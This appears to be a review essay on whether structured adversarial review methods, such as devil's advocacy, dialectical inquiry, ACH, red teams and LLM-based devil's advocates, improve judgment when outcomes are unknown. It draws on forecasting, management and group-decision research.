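# Does structured adversarial review improve judgment when outcomes are unknown?

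## What is structured adversarial review, and how can it be tested without outcomes?

Structured adversarial review is any set procedure in which a person or group has to look for faults in a judgment, plan or argument. Companies use it before large investments, armies before operations, intelligence agencies before a report goes to ministers, and banks before they rely on a mathematical model. The rationale is that people who have reached a conclusion tend to notice what supports it, a habit psychologists call confirmation bias, and that their colleagues often keep doubts to themselves. Making criticism somebody's duty should therefore expose errors that would otherwise have remained. Whether it does is hard to test, because organisations often want this kind of review for judgments whose truth nobody will learn in time, or at all.

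### Five methods and the errors they are for

In devil's advocacy, a person or subgroup has the task of criticising a proposal, without having to offer an alternative. The name comes from the Catholic Church, where for centuries an official argued against candidates for sainthood. Management writers recommend the practice to prevent premature agreement, where a group settles on a plan because no member wants to be the one who objects.

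Dialectical inquiry also requires a counter-proposal. Richard Mason, a management scholar, proposed the method for corporate planning in 1969. One side presents the plan, the other presents a plan built on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate before anyone decides. Mason wanted to expose hidden assumptions. A critic who only finds fault with a plan can fail to question the beliefs about customers or rivals that the whole plan depends on.

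In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein devised it for project teams, to reduce overconfidence in a plan that everyone has come to like. Because the exercise assumes the plan has failed, team members can describe the failure without seeming disloyal.

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) comes from Richards Heuer, a CIA officer whose articles from 1978–86 became the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists hypotheses in columns and evidence in rows, rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Heuer's chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, describes an error he calls satisficing, in which analysts pick the answer they already suspect, check whether the information supports it, and look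 no further if it does. His interest grew out of the case of Yuri Nosenko, a KGB defector. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) recounts that Heuer concluded American intelligence had made too little effort to find other explanations for events that seemed to show that Nosenko was a Soviet plant.

A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan, analysis or system, and is usually separate from the people who produced it. The term dates from Cold War exercises in which the red side played the Soviet Union. A red team looks at a plan as an opponent would, which planners find hard to do with their own. The term now covers both hired hackers and staff officers who write dissenting papers.

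A 2004 US law required the use of structured techniques of this kind in intelligence analysis. Dhami and colleagues (2019) note that American and British government handbooks both teach ACH, although few researchers had tested it. Mandel and Tetlock argue that the techniques spread because influential professionals endorsed them and other agencies did not want to fall behind.

### What it looks like to have outcomes

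Outcome feedback means learning what happened, so that someone can score a judgment and the person who made it can learn from the score. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, cite meteorologists, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, who find out quickly whether they were right and are very well calibrated. Events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Intelligence analysts rarely, if ever, get such feedback.

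Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, compared forecasts with outcomes after the fact. The forecasts came from internal reports written between March 2005 and December 2011 by 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government. The internal versions, unlike the finished reports, gave numerical probabilities, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two outside experts then determined what had happened, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both coded.

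That left 1,514 forecasts with a number and a clear outcome, and 94% of them were on the right side of 50%. A fuller measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, so lower is better. The analysts scored 0.074, compared with 0.240 for someone who always gave the share of events in this set that happened as their forecast.

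The forecasters were also too cautious. Events they rated likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they rated unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes moved every forecast except those at 0, 5 and 10 one step along the scale towards certainty, so that a 7.5 in 10 became a 9, for instance. This reduced the average departure from perfect calibration from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They fitted and tested this correction on the same forecasts, and they advise other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own record.

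Earlier work gave good reason to expect worse results. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), a journal article with the same title as Heuer's book, describes political experts who struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance when forecasting events up to five years ahead. Only counting hits and misses, not reading the reports, could show that the Canadian analysts did better. Managers reviewed their forecasts and colleagues often commented on them, and Mandel and Barnes suggest that having to defend a forecast to sceptical readers may have helped. The study cannot show why the analysts did better, because it had no comparison group whose forecasts went unchallenged.

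### Why a very small probability escapes scoring

Even in this favourable case, Mandel and Barnes left most of the analysts' judgments unscored. Of 3,881 judgments, 15% were conditional ("if X happens, then Y is likely") and 25% were explanations of past or current events. About a sixth of the remaining forecasts were worded too loosely to be given a probability. A fifth of the rest had no clear outcome, usually because the forecast was imprecise. An argument that some technology is safe enough to use consists largely of conditional claims and explanations, the kinds of judgment that Mandel and Barnes excluded.

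Very small probabilities are also hard to test. The Canadian scale went from 0 straight to 1 in 10, so assessors using it could not distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in a million. A finer scale would not help much. Suppose one assessor puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 a year and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. Ten years without a catastrophe would have a probability of about 90% under the first estimate and 99.9% under the second. The ratio is 1.1, so an observer who began undecided between the two estimates should still be nearly undecided. To establish with 95% confidence that the yearly rate is below 1 in 10,000, one would need close to 30,000 independent years without a catastrophe. Airlines can collect a record of that size because they fly the same aircraft many times, but nobody can do so for a single new technology that changes every few months.

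A catastrophe in the first year would favour the higher estimate by a factor of 100. But that evidence would come only once the harm had occurred, and in the worst cases nobody would be left to use it.

### Who lacks the answer

"No outcome feedback" can describe two situations. In most experiments on adversarial review, the experimenter knows the right answer but participants do not learn it while they work. For example, in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave analysts from one cohort a probability problem and compared the accuracy of those who had just trained in ACH with that of those who had not. In a real argument about catastrophic risk, neither the author, the critic nor the researcher studying them knows the right answer.

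An experiment of the usual kind can therefore show that a method improves judgment in people who get no feedback. Applying that result to a question nobody can settle requires assuming that whatever helped on a problem with a known answer also helps on one without. Heuer raised a similar objection in 2010, when members of an intelligence education association proposed testing ACH. He replied that unless a test replicated exactly how analysts use the method, he would be inclined to ignore it and "stick with my common sense judgment". Mandel and Tetlock find this ironic in a man who had spent years warning analysts about confirmation bias. Heuer was right that a laboratory problem differs from an analyst's daily work. But common sense is no better than a laboratory test at establishing the right answers in that work, so his objection weakens the case for ACH at least as much as the case for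 the tests.

### Yardsticks, from strongest to weakest

Questions with **a known answer** provide the best test. Kelly and Mandel, who had the population figures, asked analysts which of two cities had more people and asked them for a range that would contain a given city's population. With a known answer, a researcher can measure accuracy and calibration directly and see whether a critic's objections moved people towards the truth or away from it. However, questions with answers in a reference book are seldom like the ones for which organisations convene a red team.

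The next option is **a calculated answer**, which follows from numbers the experimenter supplies. For example, 5% of ships on a route might carry contraband, and an informant might flag 80% of the guilty ships and 10% of the innocent ones. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, the probability that a flagged ship is guilty is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. Such problems can closely resemble real analysis, since they involve rival hypotheses and imperfect evidence. They test whether people combine the numbers properly, but they can't test judgments about what the numbers should be, which is mostly what people disagree about in disputes over catastrophic risk.

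**Coherence** can be checked without knowing the outcome. A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability, so that, for instance, the chances of an event happening and not happening sum to one. Someone who gives 70% to an event and 50% to its absence has made a mistake, whatever happens. Correcting it by subtracting 10 points from each figure, to give 60% and 40%, is guaranteed to reduce the summed squared error, from 0.34 to 0.32 if the event happens and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it does not. The gain can be small, as it is here. Coherence also doesn't limit how wrong a person can be, since 99% and 1% are as coherent as 1% and 99%. It is still the strongest test available when nobody knows the answer and the probabilities themselves are in dispute.

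**Experts' quality ratings** are a less direct measure of accuracy. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, lists the nine tradecraft standards behind the scale that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence uses to grade American analysis. They include describing sources, expressing uncertainty and considering alternatives. Accuracy is the only one of the nine that a reader cannot check before the event. Ratings made after the event are open to hindsight bias. The CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* warns that this bias leads critics who know the outcome to overrate how well they would have done themselves. Raters may also disagree with one another. Mandel and Tetlock report that when analysts judged information using one grade for its source's reliability and another for its credibility, their agreement fell sharply as the two grades diverged. A high rating can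 show that a report meets a professional standard, but it is evidence of accuracy only if studies of other reports have shown that higher-rated ones tend to be more accurate.

**A change in confidence** is easy to mistake for an improvement in judgment. Kelly and Mandel gave 70 Canadian analysts a commercial calibration course that included a premortem. Before the course, the analysts' ranges for city populations were too narrow, a sign of overconfidence. Their calibration on that task was better afterwards. On true-or-false questions, however, they were underconfident before the course and more so after it. The most likely explanation, which Kelly and Mandel also give, is that the course made the analysts less confident in general without making them better at distinguishing what they knew from what they didn't. Testing only the ranges would have made the course look successful. Mandel and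 Tetlock fear that general warnings against overconfidence have the same effect throughout intelligence work. The analysts in the 1,514-forecast study were already too cautious, so a review that lowered their confidence further would have made their forecasts worse.

The last measure is **the number of reasons** or objections that people produce. A higher count shows that they followed the instruction. A manager who asks for ten ways a plan could fail will get ten, whether the plan is sound or bad. The count doesn't show whether the objections are true, whether the planners already knew of them, or whether any matters enough to change the decision. Like the expert rating and the shift in confidence, it is a proxy measure, recorded in place of accuracy.

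### Effective challenge

Bank supervisors have had to say what good criticism requires in an organisation that cannot wait for outcomes. In *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told American banks to subject their mathematical models to "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get the model changed. Effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. Critics should be separate from the people who built the model, and pay and culture should reward them for finding fault. They need the technical skill to follow the work, and enough authority that someone acts on what they find. The agencies were wary of leaving the job to a model's users, who are less likely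 to question a result that suits them.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that document, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the OCC's version. The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which both agencies issued with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It keeps effective challenge and restates its conditions as expertise, sufficient independence and organisational standing. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring it.

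Both the old concept and the new one rest on supervisors' experience, not on trials. In banking, however, the 2026 guidance pairs the challengers' criticism with "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's outputs with what then happened. It recommends this especially for models that rely heavily on expert judgment. Borrowers default or repay every month, so a bank can eventually find out whether the criticism was useful. An organisation that uses effective challenge to review an argument about a catastrophe has no such check on its critics.

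The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI as too novel and fast-changing. In November 2026, the OCC (2026) addressed those systems in a separate framework under the name "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI in general. The framework lists "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge" among sixteen components that examiners may consider when reviewing a bank's use of AI. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it creates no enforceable requirements or new expectations for banks.

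## Does assigning a critic improve group decisions?

Bank supervisors draw on experience when they recommend effective challenge. Management researchers have tested two forms of it, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, in laboratories since the 1970s. Judges in these experiments have usually rated the plans of groups that argued above those of groups that only tried to agree. There is much less evidence that the arguing groups were more accurate, because most of the early experiments with real groups used business problems that have no known answer.

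### A dispute that began in one company

*An empirical investigation of dialectical inquiry in group problem-solving technologies* (Simko, 1992) recounts how Richard Mason first tried dialectical inquiry in a company whose top executives had split into two camps, with almost opposite views of how the business worked. They had to decide soon and had no time to test either camp's assumptions. Mason presented both positions himself and showed that each camp could cite all the same ordinary operating figures, such as profit and return on investment, in its favour. The executives disagreed about the assumptions they brought to the figures, though they had thought they disagreed about the figures themselves. After watching the debate, they wrote a new plan.

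Mason and his colleague Ian Mitroff reported good results from other organisations too. But none of this fieldwork compared dialectical inquiry with another method, so it cannot show that the executives would have planned worse without it. Mason and Mitroff also wrote that they often started work in organisations where people had already lost faith in ordinary planning, and such clients might have welcomed any new procedure.

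The management researcher Richard Cosier replied in *Dialectical Inquiry in Strategic Planning* (1981) that the field evidence was inconclusive and that other studies pointed to devil's advocacy as the better method. He argued that a critic might expose hidden assumptions without anyone having to work out an alternative plan. Cosier wanted controlled experiments and had already run several.

### Individuals predicting a number

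In most of Cosier's experiments, participants worked alone, reading some advice and then predicting a number. In one that Simko describes, Cosier and Charles Schwenk asked 96 business undergraduates to predict price/earnings ratios from three cues: the current ratio (a measure of a firm's liquidity), inventory turnover and the ratio of debt to equity. In this kind of experiment, the researchers set in advance how the cues relate to the answer and how much of the answer the cues can't predict, so they can score every prediction for accuracy. Some students read only an expert's plan. Others also read a critique of it, which represented devil's advocacy, or a counter-plan, which represented dialectical inquiry.

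Cosier and Schwenk thought a critique had an advantage over two opposed plans. Readers given two plans may just choose one, even though both may rest on bad assumptions. Readers given a critique have no plans to choose between, so they are more likely to go back to the data.

Conflicting advice can also seem more useful than it is. Cosier and colleagues had 84 MBA students make predictions using pre-programmed forecasts that either opposed one another or largely agreed. The students found the opposing forecasts more helpful but did not predict significantly more accurately with them, so asking only for their opinions would have made conflict look beneficial.

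Devil's advocacy did better in a simulated shop. The same researchers had 108 undergraduates manage a small retail business with two products, making eight rounds of decisions about price, product mix, advertising and promotion. The simulation had three markets, each with its own hidden rules. After the second round, some students received a plan, some a plan and a critique, some a plan and a counter-plan, and some nothing. Students with the critique made more profit than those with the plan alone or the counter-plan in all three markets, and more than those without advice in two of them. Profit under fixed rules is an objective measure, so this is evidence that the critique improved the students' decisions.

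Comparing students who had a plan and a critique with students who had only the plan gives weaker evidence that criticism itself helps, because the critique may have helped simply by adding information. Comparing the critique with the counter-plan avoids this problem, since both groups had two documents to read.

Reading order complicates that comparison. If people always read the plan first, any tendency to give extra weight to the first or last document will look like an effect of the method. Readers can simply adopt a counter-plan they read last, but they can't do that with a critique. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs of an order effect in their own experiment and questioned how earlier researchers had set up both methods. Their objection weakens the claim that a critique beats a counter-plan. It matters less for the experiment with 84 MBA students, which found no difference in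 accuracy to explain.

These experiments are limited evidence about judgments whose outcomes are unknown, because researchers who ask people to predict a number from cues usually show them the correct value after every trial. A student who gets this feedback can learn how far to trust the plan and the critique, and can ignore whichever misleads. People reviewing an argument about a catastrophe cannot do that. The experiments don't show whether a critic would help more or less without feedback. It might help less because nobody would learn which objections were sound, or more because people without a critic would lose another way to find their mistakes.

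Cosier and John Aplin also tried the methods on working planners at the United Way of America, a charity. They posted each planner a case and a committee report, and asked for a plan. This time, judges rated the quality of the plans. They gave the most consistently low ratings to planners who had received a counter-plan, and thought those plans were too cautious. Simko points out that each planner worked alone, so the exercise left out the debate that Mason and Mitroff thought essential.

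### Groups arguing over a business case

*Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan, reports an experiment that restored the debate. Groups of MBA students analysed a business case. In the dialectical inquiry groups, one subgroup produced a plan and its supporting assumptions. The other subgroup negated those assumptions and built a counter-plan, and then the two debated. In the devil's advocacy groups, the opposing subgroup only criticised the plan. A third set of groups worked by consensus, without assigned critics.

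Management teachers and researchers then rated each group's final recommendations and the assumptions behind them. According to Simko, groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy were rated higher on both than consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry was better than devil's advocacy at bringing out assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, and more willing to keep working together and to accept their group's decision.

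MBA students may be poor stand-ins for executives. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers who did strategic planning in their jobs (*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, 1989). Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy again led to higher-quality decisions than consensus. Managers who used these two methods reported re-examining their own assumptions more, but they accepted the group's decision less. The researchers found no difference between the two methods this time.

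The managers used their methods more than once. With experience they made better decisions, re-examined their assumptions more, reacted more favourably and took less time. However, practice also helped the consensus groups, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the exercise.

Lower acceptance is usually considered a drawback of reaching a better decision this way. It is a drawback when everyone has to carry out the plan. It is less clearly one when the task is to judge whether something is true or safe, because people should be less sure after hearing a good objection. But they may also become less sure after hearing a bad one, and the questionnaires measured only how far members accepted a decision, not how far they should have.

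In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) compared each group's work with what its members could do individually. Groups using either conflict method produced better recommendations and assumptions than their average member. Their recommendations were also better than their best member's, and so were the assumptions of the dialectical inquiry groups. Consensus groups showed no significant advantage over either their average or their best member.

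This is the most encouraging result in the case experiments, because it suggests that argument can lead a group to something no member would have reached alone. The contrast with consensus calls for some caution, because a significant gain in one kind of group and a non-significant gain in another do not by themselves show that the gains differ. Comparing the gains directly would be a better test.

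A larger problem with all of these results is that nobody carried out the plans, so the judges' ratings are the only evidence that one was better than another. The judges, who were experienced management teachers, can recognise an oversight or a contradiction. But they are also likely to reward a plan that spells out its assumptions and deals with objections, which the conflict methods tell groups to do. As with grades for intelligence tradecraft, the higher ratings may therefore partly reflect procedure rather than accuracy.

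The order of reading explains less here than in the prediction experiments, because these groups wrote their own plans, talked to one another, and were compared mainly with groups that had no opposing side. One side still had to speak first, but that would also happen when people use the method at work.

### Which kind of critic?

Experiments comparing dialectical inquiry with devil's advocacy have produced conflicting results. The 1986 groups identified better assumptions with dialectical inquiry, while the managers did equally well with both methods. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994) gave 25 groups a complex planning task and had each use one of the two methods. Contrary to the 1986 result, groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions, though they took longer to write their plans.

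Stone and colleagues also sorted participants by cognitive complexity, roughly how many dimensions a person uses when thinking about a problem, so that each group contained only high scorers or only low scorers. Groups of low scorers with a devil's advocate made worse recommendations than any other groups, and their members took part less equally. A critic who only finds fault may leave such a group with nothing to build on, whereas a counter-plan offers a second option. The finding is based on about six groups of each type. Every group had an opponent, so the study cannot show whether either method was better than ordinary discussion.

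In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk (1995) compared devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and unchallenged expert advice in groups that worked face to face or by computer. Groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions to a case than the other groups. The number of solutions is a weak measure, but these groups also chose a better solution. Groups working by computer considered more solutions than face-to-face groups and liked the process more, but needed more rounds of voting to agree. Satisfaction with the final decision did not differ.

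Reviewers had disagreed about the two methods for years when Schwenk (1989) tried to settle the matter by pooling the studies statistically in *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*. A meta-analysis estimates the average size of a difference across studies, whereas a reviewer who only counts which method won in each study can mistake several small, chance differences for a pattern. Schwenk's conclusion differed from that of an earlier review of the same studies. According to Simko, Schwenk concluded that neither method was superior.

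Pooling the studies could not resolve everything, because the two camps defined dialectical inquiry differently. Cosier and Schwenk meant reading a plan and a counter-plan, while Mason and Mitroff meant an intense debate among people with a stake in the result. In 1982 Schwenk added a condition that supplied both a critique and a counter-plan, and it did better than the counter-plan alone. Michael Chanin and H. J. Shapiro objected that this was not new, because dialectical inquiry should have included the critique from the start.

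Mitroff's more fundamental objection was that dialectical inquiry is a way of discovering new alternatives, so an experiment that asks people to choose among given ones cannot test it. He was right that predicting a ratio from three cues leaves little room to invent alternatives. But if the benefit is better alternatives, there still has to be evidence that they are better, and the field cases did not provide it.

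The division persists in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019), which reviewed 52 studies from the half-century after Mason's first. The case and field studies support dialectical inquiry, while the experiments favour devil's advocacy. Results also depend on whether participants take an active part or just read what others have written. The field studies used practising managers, and the experiments used mostly students. Because the type of participant, the setting and the researchers' idea of the method all vary together, the reviews cannot establish which kind of critic an organisation should appoint.

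### Letting a business game keep the score

A computer can replace judges by calculating what a plan would have earned. *The Boundaries Extended* (Chanin and Simko, 1991) repeated the 1986 design with a business game instead of the case. Sixteen groups of four students and eight groups of four managers used dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy, consensus or no set method. Groups using dialectical inquiry spent more on plant and on research and development than any of the others, which Chanin and Simko took as a sign of long-term thinking.

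However, investing more is a better decision only if the investment pays off, and the spending figures are not evidence that it did. Each method was also tested with just two groups of managers. The experiment is more useful for checking the claim that conflict leaves participants dissatisfied. Participants were more satisfied with both conflict methods than with consensus, the opposite of the 1986 finding, and apparently found the debates exhilarating. Dissatisfaction may therefore depend on the exercise rather than always result from having a critic.

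Simko later ran the game with undergraduates, MBA students and managers, this time tracking return on investment and unit costs as well as spending. Groups using dialectical inquiry outperformed consensus groups. So did groups using a variant called dialectical exchange, in which two subgroups write plans, swap them, and each argue for the other's. The variant performed about as well as the original, and its members perceived significantly less conflict, so the method does not seem to depend on hostility between the two sides.

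A simulated firm's profits are a better measure than a judge's opinion, but players in a business game see their results after each round and can correct their strategy in the next. The older experiments thus tend to have one of two limitations. They either let participants see how they were doing or relied on ratings instead of an objective score.

### Language models as devil's advocates

A person who plays devil's advocate may have to argue a case they do not believe, and colleagues may resent them for it. Several research teams have recently given the job to a large language model, which has no social standing in the group to protect. Some of their experiments measured accuracy, and others measured only how people felt about the discussion.

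In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to question the emerging consensus in the online discussions of 12 groups, after about every eight messages. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors expected to decide part of the junior's pay. The groups chose an employee to promote and a firm to contract with. Members' average satisfaction with the quality of the decision rose from 5.31 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale, and their satisfaction with the process rose too. But the researchers had no measure of whether the groups chose well.

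In a follow-up with 24 groups, the same team again found that the model's counterarguments improved the atmosphere and members' satisfaction (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*). They also tested a version in which the junior member could privately send objections to the model, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Juniors contributed more in this version but felt less safe and less satisfied. Both experiments measured members' experience, so neither can show that a model's criticism improves decisions.

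In an earlier experiment, where the correct answers were known, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked groups to predict whether real criminal defendants had reoffended within two years (*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*). Each group also saw a statistical AI tool's prediction. The researchers had deliberately trained the tool on data that left out Black defendants with few earlier offences, and it was right in only 48% of those defendants' cases, compared with 66% overall. A devil's advocate built on GPT-3.5-turbo argued against either the tool's prediction or the group's majority view. It either asked questions at the start or took part throughout.

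The version that argued against the tool throughout the discussion helped groups better judge when to follow the tool and when to overrule it. Most of the gain came on the kinds of defendant the tool had been trained on, rather than those for whom its predictions were worst. The version that argued against the majority, as devil's advocates traditionally do, made no significant difference. GPT-3.5-turbo is much weaker than current models, so a current model arguing against the majority might have more effect.

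People who had worked with the most effective critic performed best but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, by contrast, people with a critic felt better about their decisions. Members' feelings about a review, good or bad, seem to be a poor guide to whether it improved their judgment.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain in accuracy. In the study, 138 groups of three did a "hidden profile" task, in which each member has facts that the others lack and the group can identify the best option only by pooling them. The groups had to choose the best of three job candidates, defined as the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. All members knew four ratings for each candidate, and each member privately held two more. Each member's own information pointed to a different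 candidate.

In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the conversation and could send a summary, a prompt to a quiet member, or, when members agreed too easily, a devil's advocate message proposing an alternative. It wrote either to each member privately or to the whole group. It could not see the candidates' ratings and did not know the right answer, and the members did not learn the answer before they voted. With each version, 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) chose correctly, compared with 15 of 46 (32.6%) without help.

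This experiment scored answers objectively and gave participants no feedback, a combination the older experiments lacked. It shows that a facilitator can help others find the answer without knowing it. It does not show how much the devil's advocate contributed, because all three kinds of message were tested together and nearly everyone received a summary. Córdova and colleagues also counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate. Groups with the model were far more likely to vote unanimously and sent about 60% more messages expressing agreement. Some of the gain may therefore have come from persuading a last hesitant member to accept the right answer, which is nearly the opposite of what a devil's advocate is meant to do.

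In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) assigned 281 groups of five to a GPT-4o facilitator, a human facilitator, a one-off written reminder to share information, or no help. The GPT-4o facilitator summarised the discussion and encouraged people to speak, but did not play devil's advocate. Groups with this facilitator shared more information, yet no kind of facilitation significantly changed the final decision. The absence of a critic could explain why decisions did not change.

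But the tasks differed too. Alsobay and colleagues asked groups to pick a host city for a sporting event, and arranged the facts so that every member initially favoured the same wrong city. In the later experiment, members disagreed about the job applicants from the start, so they had a reason to question one another even without a critic. Devil's advocacy is meant to correct an early consensus on the wrong answer, and Córdova and colleagues leave that situation to future experiments. They also leave open whether their facilitator would help a group when there is no decisive fact to bring out, or no correct answer to reach.

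## Does it matter whether the critic believes the criticism?

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the critic was told to disagree. Psychologists call this contrived dissent, as opposed to authentic dissent, in which critics argue what they think. Experiments suggest that people respond differently to a critic who is playing a part, even though an objection is equally sound whoever raises it. It is less certain whether they also reach worse conclusions, because the best-known experiments on the question did not measure accuracy.

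### The same words from two kinds of critic

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist, had doubted the value of devil's advocates for years before she began testing them at Berkeley in 1998. She describes two experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). In the first, four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands that ran from "$1 to $75,000" to more than $525,000. Pretests had shown that people would favour a low award, and every participant chose one below $150,000.

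A program supplied the messages that each participant thought came from three other people. On the first ballot, two of the three always agreed with the participant. In one version, the third agreed as well. In the other two, the third argued for a high award, apparently either because she believed in it or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Her arguments were identical in both cases, so any difference in their effect had to come from what participants believed about her.

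Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted the thoughts that were the participants' own, rather than paraphrases of the messages or case material, and noted which side the thoughts supported. People who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their initial view than the sincere dissenter group did.

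Nemeth concludes that a devil's advocate does the reverse of what organisations want, by leading people to convince themselves that they were right all along. But she compares the devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter. To show that a devil's advocate makes people more stubborn than they would be with no critic, she would have to compare people who faced one with the participants whom nobody contradicted.

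People might discount a devil's advocate simply because they don't know what she really thinks. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001). Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice of the experimenter typed objections from a script. In one version the accomplice was a sincere dissenter. In the others she was a devil's advocate, and participants either didn't know her real opinion, knew it was the opposite of what she was arguing, or knew she believed what she was arguing. Afterwards, participants wrote down as many solutions as they could.

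Participants who faced the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than those who faced any of the three devil's advocates. The experimenter's request to play the role was enough to remove the benefit, even when everyone knew that the advocate believed her own arguments. Nemeth suggests that people do not argue in earnest with someone who is playing a part, since that person cannot change her mind. She also thinks that a sincere dissenter's courage makes others consider that they may be wrong. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

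None of these measures captures accuracy. There is no correct award for pain and suffering to check the participants' figures against. Thinking of more reasons for a reasonable first figure does not make it less accurate, and someone who considers both sides may still move to a worse one. The quality of solutions is closer to what an organisation wants, but the researchers rated it. Nemeth also holds that dissent stimulates thought whether or not the dissenter is right. She considers this an advantage, but it means that a group cannot tell from the stimulation alone whether to change its mind.

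Outside the laboratory, sincere and assigned critics would not make identical arguments. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, argues that devil's advocates have little to gain from pressing their case and therefore often fail to challenge the consensus vigorously. If that is right, experiments that give both kinds of critic the same arguments understate the advantage of a sincere one.

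### The hidden-profile task

To test whether dissent makes groups more accurate, researchers need a question that has a right answer and that groups often get wrong. The hidden-profile task, which the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus devised in 1985, provides one. Córdova and colleagues used it to test GPT-5 as a facilitator. Suppose three people must choose between options A and B, and every advantage counts equally. Everyone knows A's three advantages. B has four, but only one is known to everyone. Each person knows one of the other three that nobody else knows.

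| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Advantages that everyone knows | 3 | 1 |
| Further advantages that each person alone knows | 0 | 1 |
| Total that each person can count | 3 | 2 |
| Total that the group knows between them | 3 | 4 |

Each person prefers A, by three advantages to two, although the group has enough information to see that B is better, by four to three. If they start with a vote, they will find that they agree and may stop there. Discussion may not help much either, because all three people can bring up a shared fact but only one can bring up a private fact. If each person mentions any given fact half the time, a shared fact will come up in seven discussions out of eight, but all three of B's private advantages will come up together in only one.

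Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) report in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* that 83% of Stasser and Titus's groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did when the facts were divided among members in a hidden profile. The task measures accuracy without telling groups whether they chose correctly, and it reproduces the mistaken consensus that devil's advocacy is meant to correct.

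### Real disagreement and correct choices

Stasser and Titus expected groups to do better if their members disagreed at the start, but only 12% of the groups meant to disagree chose correctly, compared with 24% of those meant to agree. However, they had tried to produce disagreement indirectly, by giving members different facts. A later analysis found that at most 15 of 57 groups had held the intended mix of opinions.

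Schulz-Hardt and colleagues therefore grouped people by their opinions. Students played members of an airline's selection committee and had to choose one of four pilots. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But every student received only a partial information sheet, which listed three good and three bad points for C, and four good and two bad for each rival. In pretests, 87% of students with the full information chose C, compared with 11% of those with a partial sheet. In the experiment, students studied their sheets and privately recorded a choice. The researchers then put them into groups of three based on those choices.

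| Opinions before the discussion | Groups that chose correctly |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and none preferred the right candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the right candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| All members had the full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Dissent thus helped even when no group member initially preferred the right candidate. Some of these groups chose that candidate after discussion, but three-quarters still chose wrongly. The statistical evidence for this benefit is modest, since chance alone would produce a difference that large about 4% of the time. Having a member who preferred the right candidate helped more, although the information on that member's sheet was not enough to show that the candidate was best. Whether the group was split two against one or three ways made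 no difference.

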